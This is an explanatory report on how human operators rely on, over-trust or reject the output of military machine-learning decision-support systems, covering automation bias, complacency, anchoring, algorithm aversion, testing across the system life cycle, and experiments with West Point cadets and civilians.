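# Human operators, psychology and bias across the life cycle of military machine-learning systems

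## What is a human-machine team, and why test the people in it?

Armed forces use machine learning (ML) to process more images, signals and reports than their staff could review. ML is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning (DL) is ML that uses many-layered neural networks. Many military ML systems advise, warn or cue a person rather than act on their own, so the outcome depends on what that person does with the output. Human judgement affects such a system from the first collection of data to the last update.

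An image analyst might have to report which aircraft are on a foreign airfield. A vision model scans each new satellite image, draws a box around every object it classifies as an aircraft, and labels it "bomber" or "transport" with a confidence score. The analyst looks at the boxes, accepts or changes each label, and sends a report to a commander.

The analyst in this example is an *operator*, a term for anyone who uses or supervises a system's output in a military task. The commander who acts on the report is also an operator. The model and the screen that displays its boxes form a *decision-support system*, which is software that offers detections, rankings or recommendations for a person to accept or reject. The analyst and the software are a *human-machine team* if someone has arranged the work so that each depends on the other to reach a shared goal. The Atlantic Council (2023), a Washington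 think tank, uses the phrase both for people working with semiautonomous machines and for people working with AI agents that have no physical form. Researchers dispute whether software should be called a "teammate", but the arrangement of the work matters either way. Nobody is looking for the aircraft that the model missed if the analyst looks only at the boxes, but the software saves much less time if the analyst searches the whole image first.

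The *life cycle* of the system has three stages. During development, engineers gather airfield images, annotators mark the aircraft in them, and the engineers train a model on the marked images and test it. Deployment, or fielding, begins when a unit receives the system and its analysts start to use it for real reports. Sustainment means monitoring, updating, retraining and supporting the system after that. The stages form a loop because what happens in the field determines what the engineers retrain on. People make judgements at every stage, although the analyst at the screen is the most visible of them.

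### What machine learning changes for the operator

Fitting people and equipment together is an old military problem. A committee advising the US Department of the Air Force noted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that poor cockpit design had limited performance in the Vietnam War, and that the fit between crew and aircraft received close attention in the decades that followed. Before AI, aircrews gained confidence in a system because testing and long operational use had taught them how it failed, how to recognize a fault, and how to respond. An analyst working with an ML model has much less of this knowledge.

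One reason is that the model learns what a bomber looks like from examples rather than a written description, so its competence depends on which examples the developers had. The committee asked for training data that are both sound and complete. Sound data consist of legitimate examples of the input. Complete data cover all the inputs that could occur, which is far harder because rare events yield few images and events that have not yet happened yield none except in simulation. Engineers can fill gaps with synthetic images, but the gaps are difficult to find. Operators therefore have a new need to know something about what was in the training data. An analyst who knows that the developers had only a handful of images of one bomber type can check the model's identifications of that type more carefully.

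The second difficulty is brittleness under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Snow on the runway, a new satellite sensor, a low sun or a fresh paint scheme could produce such a shift. The National Academies committee, which used the term "domain shift", warned that deployed models can perform in unexpected ways when operating conditions change. A failed radar often leaves a blank screen, but the software may keep drawing boxes and printing scores with no sign of trouble. The analyst then has to notice a change in conditions, such as the weather, and suspect the model for that reason alone.

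Deep-learning models are also opaque. An analyst who identifies a blurred shape as a bomber can explain to a colleague that the wings are swept, but a deep network has millions of numerical weights, and no one can read a reason directly from them. Opacity also makes testing harder. In its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental test and evaluation (DT&E), the US Department of Defense (DoD) cautions that black-box components lead to unknown performance in scenarios that nobody has tested. To check the model, the operator has to go back to the image and form a separate opinion, which takes up time the software was supposed to save.

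Finally, the model changes. When performance drops in the field, engineers retrain the model on newly collected data, and someone must then evaluate and deploy the new version. The National Academies committee expected this process to continue for the lifetime of the system. The committee called systems that learn continuously particularly vexing, because they keep changing while they are being tested. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), judged the department "not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Updates can also make an analyst's experience with the model out of date. After six months an analyst may have learned that the model confuses transports with bombers at dusk. An update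 could remove that weakness and introduce another, and the analyst would then doubt the model in the wrong cases.

### Why accuracy on stored images is not enough

Militaries check new systems through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing produces data about how the system behaves, and evaluation means judging what those data mean for the mission. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose. In the airfield example, a specification might require correct labels on 90% of a stored set of images, and a tester could verify this in an afternoon without an analyst. But the system's purpose is a correct report to the commander, which the analyst writes, so validation has to include the analyst.

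Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let *p* be the share of aircraft that the model labels correctly. Let *a* be the share of correct labels that the analyst accepts, and *r* the share of wrong labels that the analyst corrects. With only two possible labels, changing a wrong label always gives the right one, so the accuracy *T* of the team is

*T* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

A test on stored images measures only *p*. The other two quantities depend on the analyst, the display, the workload and the difficulty of the image.

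In an invented example, an early version of the model labels 900 of 1,000 aircraft correctly. The analyst, who knows that it makes mistakes, accepts 97% of the correct labels and corrects 70% of the wrong ones, so the final report is right about 943 aircraft. An improved version labels 940 correctly. Because errors are now rarer, the analyst looks less closely, accepting 99% of the correct labels but correcting only 10% of the wrong ones, and the report is right about 937. The model has improved by four percentage points, but the team has become slightly worse, and the analyst now makes the report slightly less accurate than the model's own labels.

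By the same formula, a human check improves accuracy only if the analyst corrects more wrong labels than he or she spoils right ones, or (1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × (1 − *a*). An analyst who overturns 1% of correct labels must correct more than about 16% of the model's errors if the model is 94% accurate, and more than 99% of them if it is 99% accurate. A better model can therefore make a human check harder to justify on accuracy alone.

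This is a simplification, because *a* and *r* vary from image to image. A blurred picture that misleads the model may well mislead the analyst too, which lowers *r* on the very images where the team needs it to be high. A count of correct labels also treats all mistakes as equal, but a commander may care much more about a missed bomber than about a mislabelled transport.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by a separate committee, cites a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system's accuracy was comparable to human specialists' under controlled conditions, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues, who reported the case in 2020, identified several social and environmental factors that contributed to the failure and came to light only in the field. The case shows that a system can pass an accuracy test and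 still fail where it is used, though it is a medical example and not evidence that the clinicians misjudged good advice.

Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, used a testbed closer to a military task, involving improvised explosive devices (IEDs). Singh held technical performance constant and changed only how the human was integrated with the AI, and the results changed significantly. The human appears to be at least partly simulated. In one arrangement, a threshold falls after each correct AI decision, to represent growing trust, and rises by 20% after the team encounters an IED. The result is therefore good evidence that a team's arrangement can matter, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of what would happen with real soldiers.

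The 2023 National Academies committee proposed judging a human-AI system by how well the people using it perform their tasks. One basic measure of success is whether the combination does better than the human alone, the AI alone or the previous version. In the invented example above, the improved model fails two of these comparisons. The committee conceded that such measures are difficult to formulate, particularly because early versions of a model often perform worse than the non-AI system they are meant to replace.

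The aim of testing the people in a team is to find out what ordinary operators do with the output under realistic conditions, rather than to grade individual analysts, so that developers can change the display, the procedure or the training. The committee argued for giving human readiness the same weight as technology readiness, which the Pentagon rates from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (a system proven in its operational environment). In its view, operators of existing military systems had compensated for poor human readiness with substantial and sustained effort, working around bad design. It expected this to become a more serious problem with AI systems that depend on continuous human interaction.

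### The 2020 WestExec report

On 5 October 2020, WestExec Advisors, a Washington advisory firm, released *Building Trust Through Testing*, a report on whether military testing was adequate for ML. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, wrote it with Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser, and Gabrielle Chefitz of WestExec. Its subtitle called for DoD to adapt its TEVV enterprise to "Machine Learning Systems, Including Deep Learning Systems". Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* records a $540,000 contract to produce and distribute the report, which the funder placed under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

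The three authors' central argument was that robust TEVV would increase trust in ML systems and so speed up their deployment, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They cited difficulties including brittleness, data availability and complex system integration, according to CSET's account of the launch event. They asked DoD to invest in priority research areas with industry and academia, create a coordinating body for TEVV, and adopt a testing and safety framework tailored to risk. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, reprinted from the trade outlet FedScoop, adds proposals for a cross-functional team reporting to the office of the deputy secretary and for new budget authority to buy testing tools from the private sector.

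According to the opening of the WestExec report, ML can enable human-machine teaming that maximises performance and reduces the risk to soldiers, and can increase the speed and quality of human decisions. At the report's launch, panellist Jane Pinelis, then head of testing and evaluation at the JAIC, said that designers often automate tools to help people, but that it is also important "to consider how the humans might behave" and to ensure that this behaviour is consistent with ethical principles.

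Her remark points to a weakness in the argument from trust, since more trust helps only where operators trust a system less than its performance deserves. An analyst who already accepts nearly every label needs to trust the system less, or at least more selectively. The 2023 National Academies committee preferred the term "justified confidence", which a user builds up over time and which depends on the task, the system's record and the user's familiarity with it. The committee also noted that inexperienced users risk placing too much or too little confidence in the machine.

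The human side of the problem has since received more attention. The National Academies committee of 2022 drew on decades of research showing that people often struggle to oversee automated systems. It blamed both human limits, such as poor vigilance, and designs that leave people disengaged or bias their decisions. Measurement has been slower to develop. In 2023 the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for devising and assessing measures of how well people and systems fit together, and DoD's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes the department's own models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature. DoD's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on AI-enabled systems, does ask for testers to join a project early in development, because developers refine a model continually and each refinement needs evaluation.

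### Two meanings of bias

The 2022 National Academies committee included the reduction of "human and AI bias" among the research areas it set out. The phrase covers two different kinds of bias, which are easy to confuse and can cause each other. Bias in data or in a model's output is a skew. For example, the training images contain too few aircraft of one type, and the model mislabels that type more often than others. Bias in human judgement is a systematic error in how people weigh evidence, such as seeing what they expect to see. An engineer can look for the skew by comparing the model's outputs with a reliable record, but finding the error of judgement requires observing people at work.

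Suppose the annotators who label the training images know that a certain airfield is a bomber base. When a blurred shape could be a bomber or a transport, they tend to write "bomber" because they expect bombers there. The model learns this skew from the data and labels blurred transports at bases of this kind as bombers. After deployment, an analyst accepts one of these labels although the shape of the wings suggests a transport. Psychologists call this automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. During sustainment, the engineers add the analyst's accepted labels to the training data, and the next version of the model learns the same mistake.

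A test on stored images could miss all of this. If the same annotators labelled the test set, its labels contain the same errors, and the model scores higher for repeating them. Collecting more images would not help if the annotators kept labelling them the same way. Testers would need an independent record of what stood on the airfield, perhaps a sharper image from another day or a report from the ground, and would need to compare it separately with the annotators' labels, the model's output and the analyst's decisions. The loop can also correct errors, because an analyst who notices the wings and corrects the label gives the engineers the example their first data set lacked.

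## How do people misjudge a machine's advice?

An analyst relies on a model too much when they accept its "bomber" label for an aircraft whose wings suggest a transport. The same analyst might also reject a correct label, or never look at the corner of the airfield where the model drew no box. These errors have different causes, and a measure that reduces one can increase another. A stern warning about false labels, for example, could lead the analyst to reject correct ones.

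### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude towards a machine, while *reliance* is what an operator does with its output. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, follows John Lee and Katrina See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A questionnaire can measure trust, but reliance shows only in a record of decisions, such as which labels an analyst accepted and which parts of the image they skipped.

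People can rely on a machine's advice more or less than they trust it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe, radiologists rated AI advice lower in quality than human advice but followed it anyway. Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists and found that trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how far they relied on the software. An analyst may accept labels from a model she distrusts because 300 images are waiting, or check every label from a model she trusts completely because her unit's procedure requires it. Surveying soldiers about their trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing them at work.

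Some researchers divide reliance further. Alarcon and Capiola, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, use *reliance* only for doing nothing when the machine gives no signal, and call acting on a signal *compliance* (*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, 2025). A sentry whose intruder alarm often sounds for no reason might stop responding to it but still assume that silence means nobody is there.

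*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. An analyst who trusts the airfield model on clear summer images and doubts it in snow has calibrated trust. An analyst who trusts it moderately in both seasons may have the right level of trust on average, but has too little in summer and too much in snow. Lee and See called the result of too much trust *misuse* and the result of too little *disuse*. Slides from the National Academies, which plot trust against reliability, add the difficult case of a failure so rare that the typical user never meets one, so complete trust would fit everything that user has seen.

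In a 2024 study that Romeo and Conti review, Duan and colleagues found that users tend to transfer trust from one AI system to another, which people seldom do between human colleagues. An officer who has had a good year with a logistics tool could therefore trust a targeting tool more than its own record justifies.

### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automation bias in aviation in the 1990s, described it as a shortcut in which the operator uses the machine's cue instead of searching carefully for evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) still applies that description to military software. In a 1999 simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. The medical article *Black Box Warning* quotes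 an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all of it.

The shortcut produces two types of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when a counter-drone operator engages a returning friendly drone that the software has marked "hostile", although the flight schedule shows it is due. An *omission error* is failing to act because the software raised no alert, as when the operator does nothing about an attacking drone that is visible on a camera.

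Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the harm done by bad advice with the harm of losing help. Their participants ran a simulated process-control plant with an aid that was right for several trials, then either became unavailable or gave a wrong diagnosis. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy far more. Bad advice can also lead people to abandon a correct answer they already have. Clinicians did this 6% to 11% of the time, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which takes the figure from a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt.

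Omission errors seem harder to prevent than commission errors. An analyst can inspect a wrong box on an image, but has to search the whole image to find a target the software didn't mark. Matzen and colleagues found in 2024 that people had more trouble noticing targets the software had missed than its false alarms. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, the less experienced readers made more commission errors, but omission errors were similar at every level of experience. Romeo and Conti report both results.

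Not everyone accepts automation bias as a separate phenomenon. Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review, one of them with 124 police officers, found that people followed advice that agreed with what they already believed and doubted the rest, which is *confirmation bias*. The two accounts predict different behaviour from an analyst who expects bombers at a certain base. An analyst with confirmation bias would accept a wrong "bomber" label there but question a wrong "transport" label, while one with automation bias would accept both. Romeo and Conti object that confirmation bias cannot explain why people follow wrong advice despite their stated reluctance. It also fits poorly with clinicians who abandon their own correct decision. Both biases probably operate, and researchers cannot tell them apart unless they record what people thought before the advice arrived.

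Newer software may make the problem worse, but the evidence does not establish this. The 2026 review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a large language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. Another 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, says it is plausible that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

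### Complacency, vigilance and situation awareness

*Complacency* is checking a machine too little because attention has moved to something else. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty participants flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine's detection rate either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the switching one. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

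People appear to neglect automated systems mainly because other tasks compete for their attention. A watch officer who follows ship movements, answers the radio and supervises software that classifies contacts is likely to neglect the software first, because it seems to be working. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both problems in experts and novices, and reported that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

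*Vigilance decline* can occur even when the operator has no competing task. Attention weakens during a long, monotonous watch for something rare, and researchers have recorded the decline in cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated train driving and industrial process control. Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a founding paper on the subject, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A guard who monitors perimeter cameras in case the detection software misses an intruder has to do this for a whole shift. Better software makes the guard's task harder, because misses become rarer. The good results for single-task monitoring in the 1993 experiment are weak evidence that the guard will stay attentive, since its sessions lasted only 30 minutes.

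*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Operators can lose it when they are "out of the loop", meaning that the machine does the work and they don't need to keep track of events. Bainbridge's central irony was that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people the difficult ones, including taking control when the automation fails. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues noted that automation may harm both a pilot's awareness of the system and the ability to return to manual control. For example, a drone might fly itself for three hours, then hand over control when an enemy jams its satellite navigation. The operator must work out its position, fuel and heading before making any useful decision, and may have only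 seconds to do so.

Staying out of the loop is sometimes correct, however. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual instructs them to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). This is reasonable to ask of pilots because a launch is over in moments, but it is much less reasonable to ask of the drone operator.

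### Anchoring on the first answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency of the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgments. An analyst who reads "bomber, 87%" before studying the image starts from that answer and tends to look for features that support it. In a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

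People can misjudge an AI's advice whether they see it before or after forming their own opinion. According to Romeo and Conti, Cabitza and colleagues compared the two sequences with radiologists and cardiologists in 2023. Showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy overall, but also increased the influence of its wrong answers. When the doctors judged first, their own answer became the anchor. Some held to it against the AI's advice, and others became complacent when the AI agreed with them.

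First impressions of a whole system have a similar effect. Nourani and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A demonstration on hand-picked, cloudless images could therefore lead a unit to trust the system too much before using it on the unit's own images.

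### Algorithm aversion

People show *algorithm aversion* when they reject a machine's advice despite knowing that it is better than the alternative. If they do not know this, rejecting the advice may be prudent. For example, an analyst who overrules a model trained on desert airfields when the runway is covered in snow is not showing algorithm aversion.

People misjudge a machine's advice partly because they expect it to be perfect. Alarcon and Capiola describe a "perfect automation schema", which combines high expectations of machines with the belief that a machine should be abandoned once it errs. A helicopter mechanic who thinks this way might stop using a predictive-maintenance tool after it prompts one needless gearbox inspection, even if the tool finds more faults than the fixed schedule does. Familiarity with the task may also matter. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people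 were reluctant to let an algorithm predict students' grades. When Jessup and colleagues repeated the work in 2024, they found the same aversion for grades but excessive trust when the task was to classify software repositories, about which participants may have known too little to hold an opinion. The same officer could therefore distrust a machine on a familiar task and trust it too much on an unfamiliar one.

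Rejecting a machine's correct advice can have consequences as serious as those of automation bias. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

### Why steady accuracy breeds over-reliance

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed research from health care and human factors and reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of an erratic machine are regularly reminded that it can fail. When a machine is highly accurate, each correct answer makes operators more likely to expect the next to be correct, while checking takes as much effort as before and almost never finds an error. They then turn to other work and get little practice in recognising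 wrong answers.

In the 1993 simulator experiment, a routine with a constant *low* detection rate also bred complacency, which suggests that steadiness itself matters. The difficulty of checking advice matters too. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people who had only one task, typically diagnosis, when the advice was complicated to verify. An analyst faces the same difficulty with a blurred satellite image. Lyell and Coiera also warned that few of the studies they reviewed had tested statistically whether people with an aid did worse than a control group without one.

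None of this is a reason to prefer an erratic machine. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, the bias lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while using AI raised it by more than nine overall.

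### What average accuracy hides

The airfield formula also covers advice with more than two possible answers, once its terms count how often the operator ends up right. Here *a* is the accuracy of the machine (*p* in the airfield example), *r*1 is the chance that the operator ends up right when the advice is right, and *r*2 is the same chance when the advice is wrong:

team accuracy = *a* × *r*1 + (1 − *a*) × *r*2

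In a hypothetical example, a machine's advice is right 90% of the time. One operator checks the advice and decides correctly in 95% of cases when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. Another operator defers to the machine and decides correctly in 99% of cases when the advice is right and 10% when it is wrong. Overall, the checking operator is right in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 90.5% of cases, and the deferring operator in 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 90.1%.

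| Machine accuracy | Checking operator | Deferring operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.928 | 0.946 |
| 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.901 |
| 0.60 | 0.770 | 0.634 |

At 90% machine accuracy, the two operators' scores differ by four cases in a thousand, too few to distinguish from luck in a test of that size. Above about 91%, the deferring operator scores better, and a commander who compared averages would choose that operator as the example to follow. If snow or enemy decoys then reduce the machine's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the checking operator's accuracy falls by 13.5 percentage points and the deferring operator's by almost 27. Each point of lost machine accuracy lowers the team's accuracy by *r*1 − *r*2 points, which is 0.45 for the checking operator and 0.89 for the deferring one. Average accuracy hides this over-reliance until conditions change, but testers can find it earlier by separately scoring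 the cases where the machine is wrong. At 90% accuracy there are 100 such cases in a thousand, and the checking operator ends up right on 50 of them and the deferring operator on 10.

As in the airfield example, the operator's rates would change in practice. An operator who noticed a run of failures might start to check more carefully.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues involving 27 radiologists. They first read ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. With correct advice, inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time and very experienced readers 82.3%. With wrong advice, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, widening the gap between the groups from less than three points to more than 25. The AI was simulated and erred far more often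 than a product fit for use should, so these figures describe how people respond to supposed AI advice and do not predict error rates in a clinic, let alone an intelligence cell.

### Stress, fatigue, time pressure, rank and accountability

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that time limits, workload, task difficulty and stress can either worsen or reduce automation bias. Most of the detailed evidence comes from civilians, and it covers some mechanisms much better than others.

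**Time pressure** strengthens anchoring. In a 2023 civilian experiment with 40 people, Cao and colleagues found that a shorter time to decide increased the influence of the AI's suggestion, while a longer look at the problem beforehand led people to trust their own judgement. The effect was weaker in a spatial-reasoning task than in a counting task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue, without testing it, that the need to decide faster could lead officers to delegate to software even when they know it makes errors. Time pressure does not necessarily reduce aversion to a machine's advice, since rejecting advice unread is as quick as accepting it.

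**Stress and workload** have less consistent effects. High workload draws attention away from the machine, which is how complacency arises. Yet Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, unexpectedly found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the number of automation-bias errors. Sato and colleagues (2020) had 40 people do a tracking task while monitoring a system whose alarm was 70% reliable. Those in the high-risk condition reported more trust, particularly under heavy load, but still monitored the system effectively. Extreme stress may also push operators towards aversion, as it appears to have done aboard the Vincennes, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

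Fatigue probably increases complacency and reduces vigilance and situation awareness. People are least likely to catch an error at the end of a shift, when they are handling several tasks and using a system that is usually reliable, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists fatigue among the conditions that worsen complacency and loss of situation awareness. Both papers concern medicine, and they summarise the problem without measuring how much fatigue adds to it or at what level it starts to matter. It is still reasonable to extrapolate from them to a night watch at sea.

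The effect of rank is largely unmeasured. Seniority alone does not seem to prevent misjudgment. Keding and Meissner found in 2021 that AI advice led 150 senior executives to overestimate its reliability, although it also improved their decisions. Adding a second person does not guarantee a correction either, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. In a military team, a junior analyst who doubts a label that a superior has already accepted must contradict the superior as well as the machine. One person's anchoring on the label could therefore spread to the whole team, but civilian studies of executives and crews do not test this.

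Studies disagree on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier flight-simulation studies that found less bias among people who were responsible for their performance. Its own experiment, in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard, did not replicate that result. Participants warned about system errors clicked an average of 22 times in one set of detailed candidate data, compared with 12 in the control group. Those told only that they were responsible for the decision clicked about 15 times, and responsibility had no significant effect on checking. Unlike the participants who were warned, they had been given no reason to doubt the output and no information about where the software might fail.

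Fear of blame could also change which error an operator makes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An air-defence operator who expects an inquiry may therefore risk missing an attacker rather than fire on an aircraft that the software has not flagged.

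## What have experiments with military personnel and national-security tasks found?

Most experiments on misjudged advice have tested civilians, many of them clinicians. Those findings may not carry over to soldiers, who differ from civilians in their selection, their training and the possible consequences of their mistakes. A few recent experiments used military tasks, and some of them recruited cadets, officers or serving personnel. Their results differ on whether people rely on machines too much or too little, partly because the experiments measured different things.

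### A curve from nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by comparing its features with a guide. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and with feedback on every answer. They then did ten real rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft.

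After each answer, a supposed team member gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. It either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random. These three differences made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

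Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about the technology. They theorized that people with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little background overestimate how well they understand it (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and people with extensive background rely on it about as much as they should. They built an index of AI background from quiz questions, general familiarity and practical experience. The estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% at the peak and 16% at the top. When measured against familiarity alone, the chance rose more, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

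Changing an answer shows reliance, but it is automation bias only when the advice was wrong. Here the advice was right about half the time, so many of the changes were improvements. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring judgement in a smaller analysis of participants who had done badly when practising, which looked at changes that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The share that were corrections rose from around 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people use it well, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

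The falling half of the curve is less certain than the rising half. In the regression, the part that depends on AI background, *x*, is 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², which peaks at *x* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the estimated decline depends on a small minority. The 16% also appears to be the estimate for an index score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, the same formula gives about 19%, roughly the value at the start of the curve. Without statistical controls, the averages peak at a much lower score, near the mean of 0.22.

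The participants were also bad at the task. In practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer when a well-tested system disagrees. Participants with no correct practice answers changed their minds after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Part of the reliance in this experiment therefore reflects people's doubts about their own ability, and an experienced image analyst would have fewer such doubts.

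### Cadets and civilians on the same task

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers had competing predictions that cadets might be more prone to automation bias, because armies value speed and most officers know little about how AI works, or less prone, because West Point teaches cadets about military technology and its limits. They also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians.

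They scored only the five easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against visible features. They counted switching to a wrong answer on AI advice as automation bias, and failing to switch to a right answer as algorithm aversion. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Algorithm aversion rates were almost the same, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, contrary to the third prediction.

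These percentages are easy to misread because their denominators include trials in which the error could not occur. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should produce about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the paper's total of 516. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, close to the paper's total of 1,592. The totals therefore seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, but they received it in only about half of the 516 trials, so they followed it about 8% of the time (20 of 258). The equivalent figure for civilians is about 18%.

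After adjusting for sex, age, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, the regression estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These estimates are about twice as high because the regression used only the 870 trials with wrong advice.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
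| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change when AI advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The second pair of rates measures what a commander would want to know, how often people follow the machine when it is wrong, but it probably understates the problem. A participant who had already made the same mistake as the machine had no reason to change, and the scoring does not count that as automation bias. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice would have contradicted a correct first answer in 77% of the cadets' wrong-advice trials and 52% of the civilians'. In those trials, about 11% of cadets' answers and 35% of civilians' would have changed for the worse.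 These figures are rough because the real rounds had a time limit, but they suggest that the gap between the groups may be wider than the published one.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. About 258 of the cadets' trials should have included correct advice, and the study counted aversion in 229 of them, or almost nine in ten. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected that much good advice. Many had probably given the right answer already, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals do not fit such a filter.

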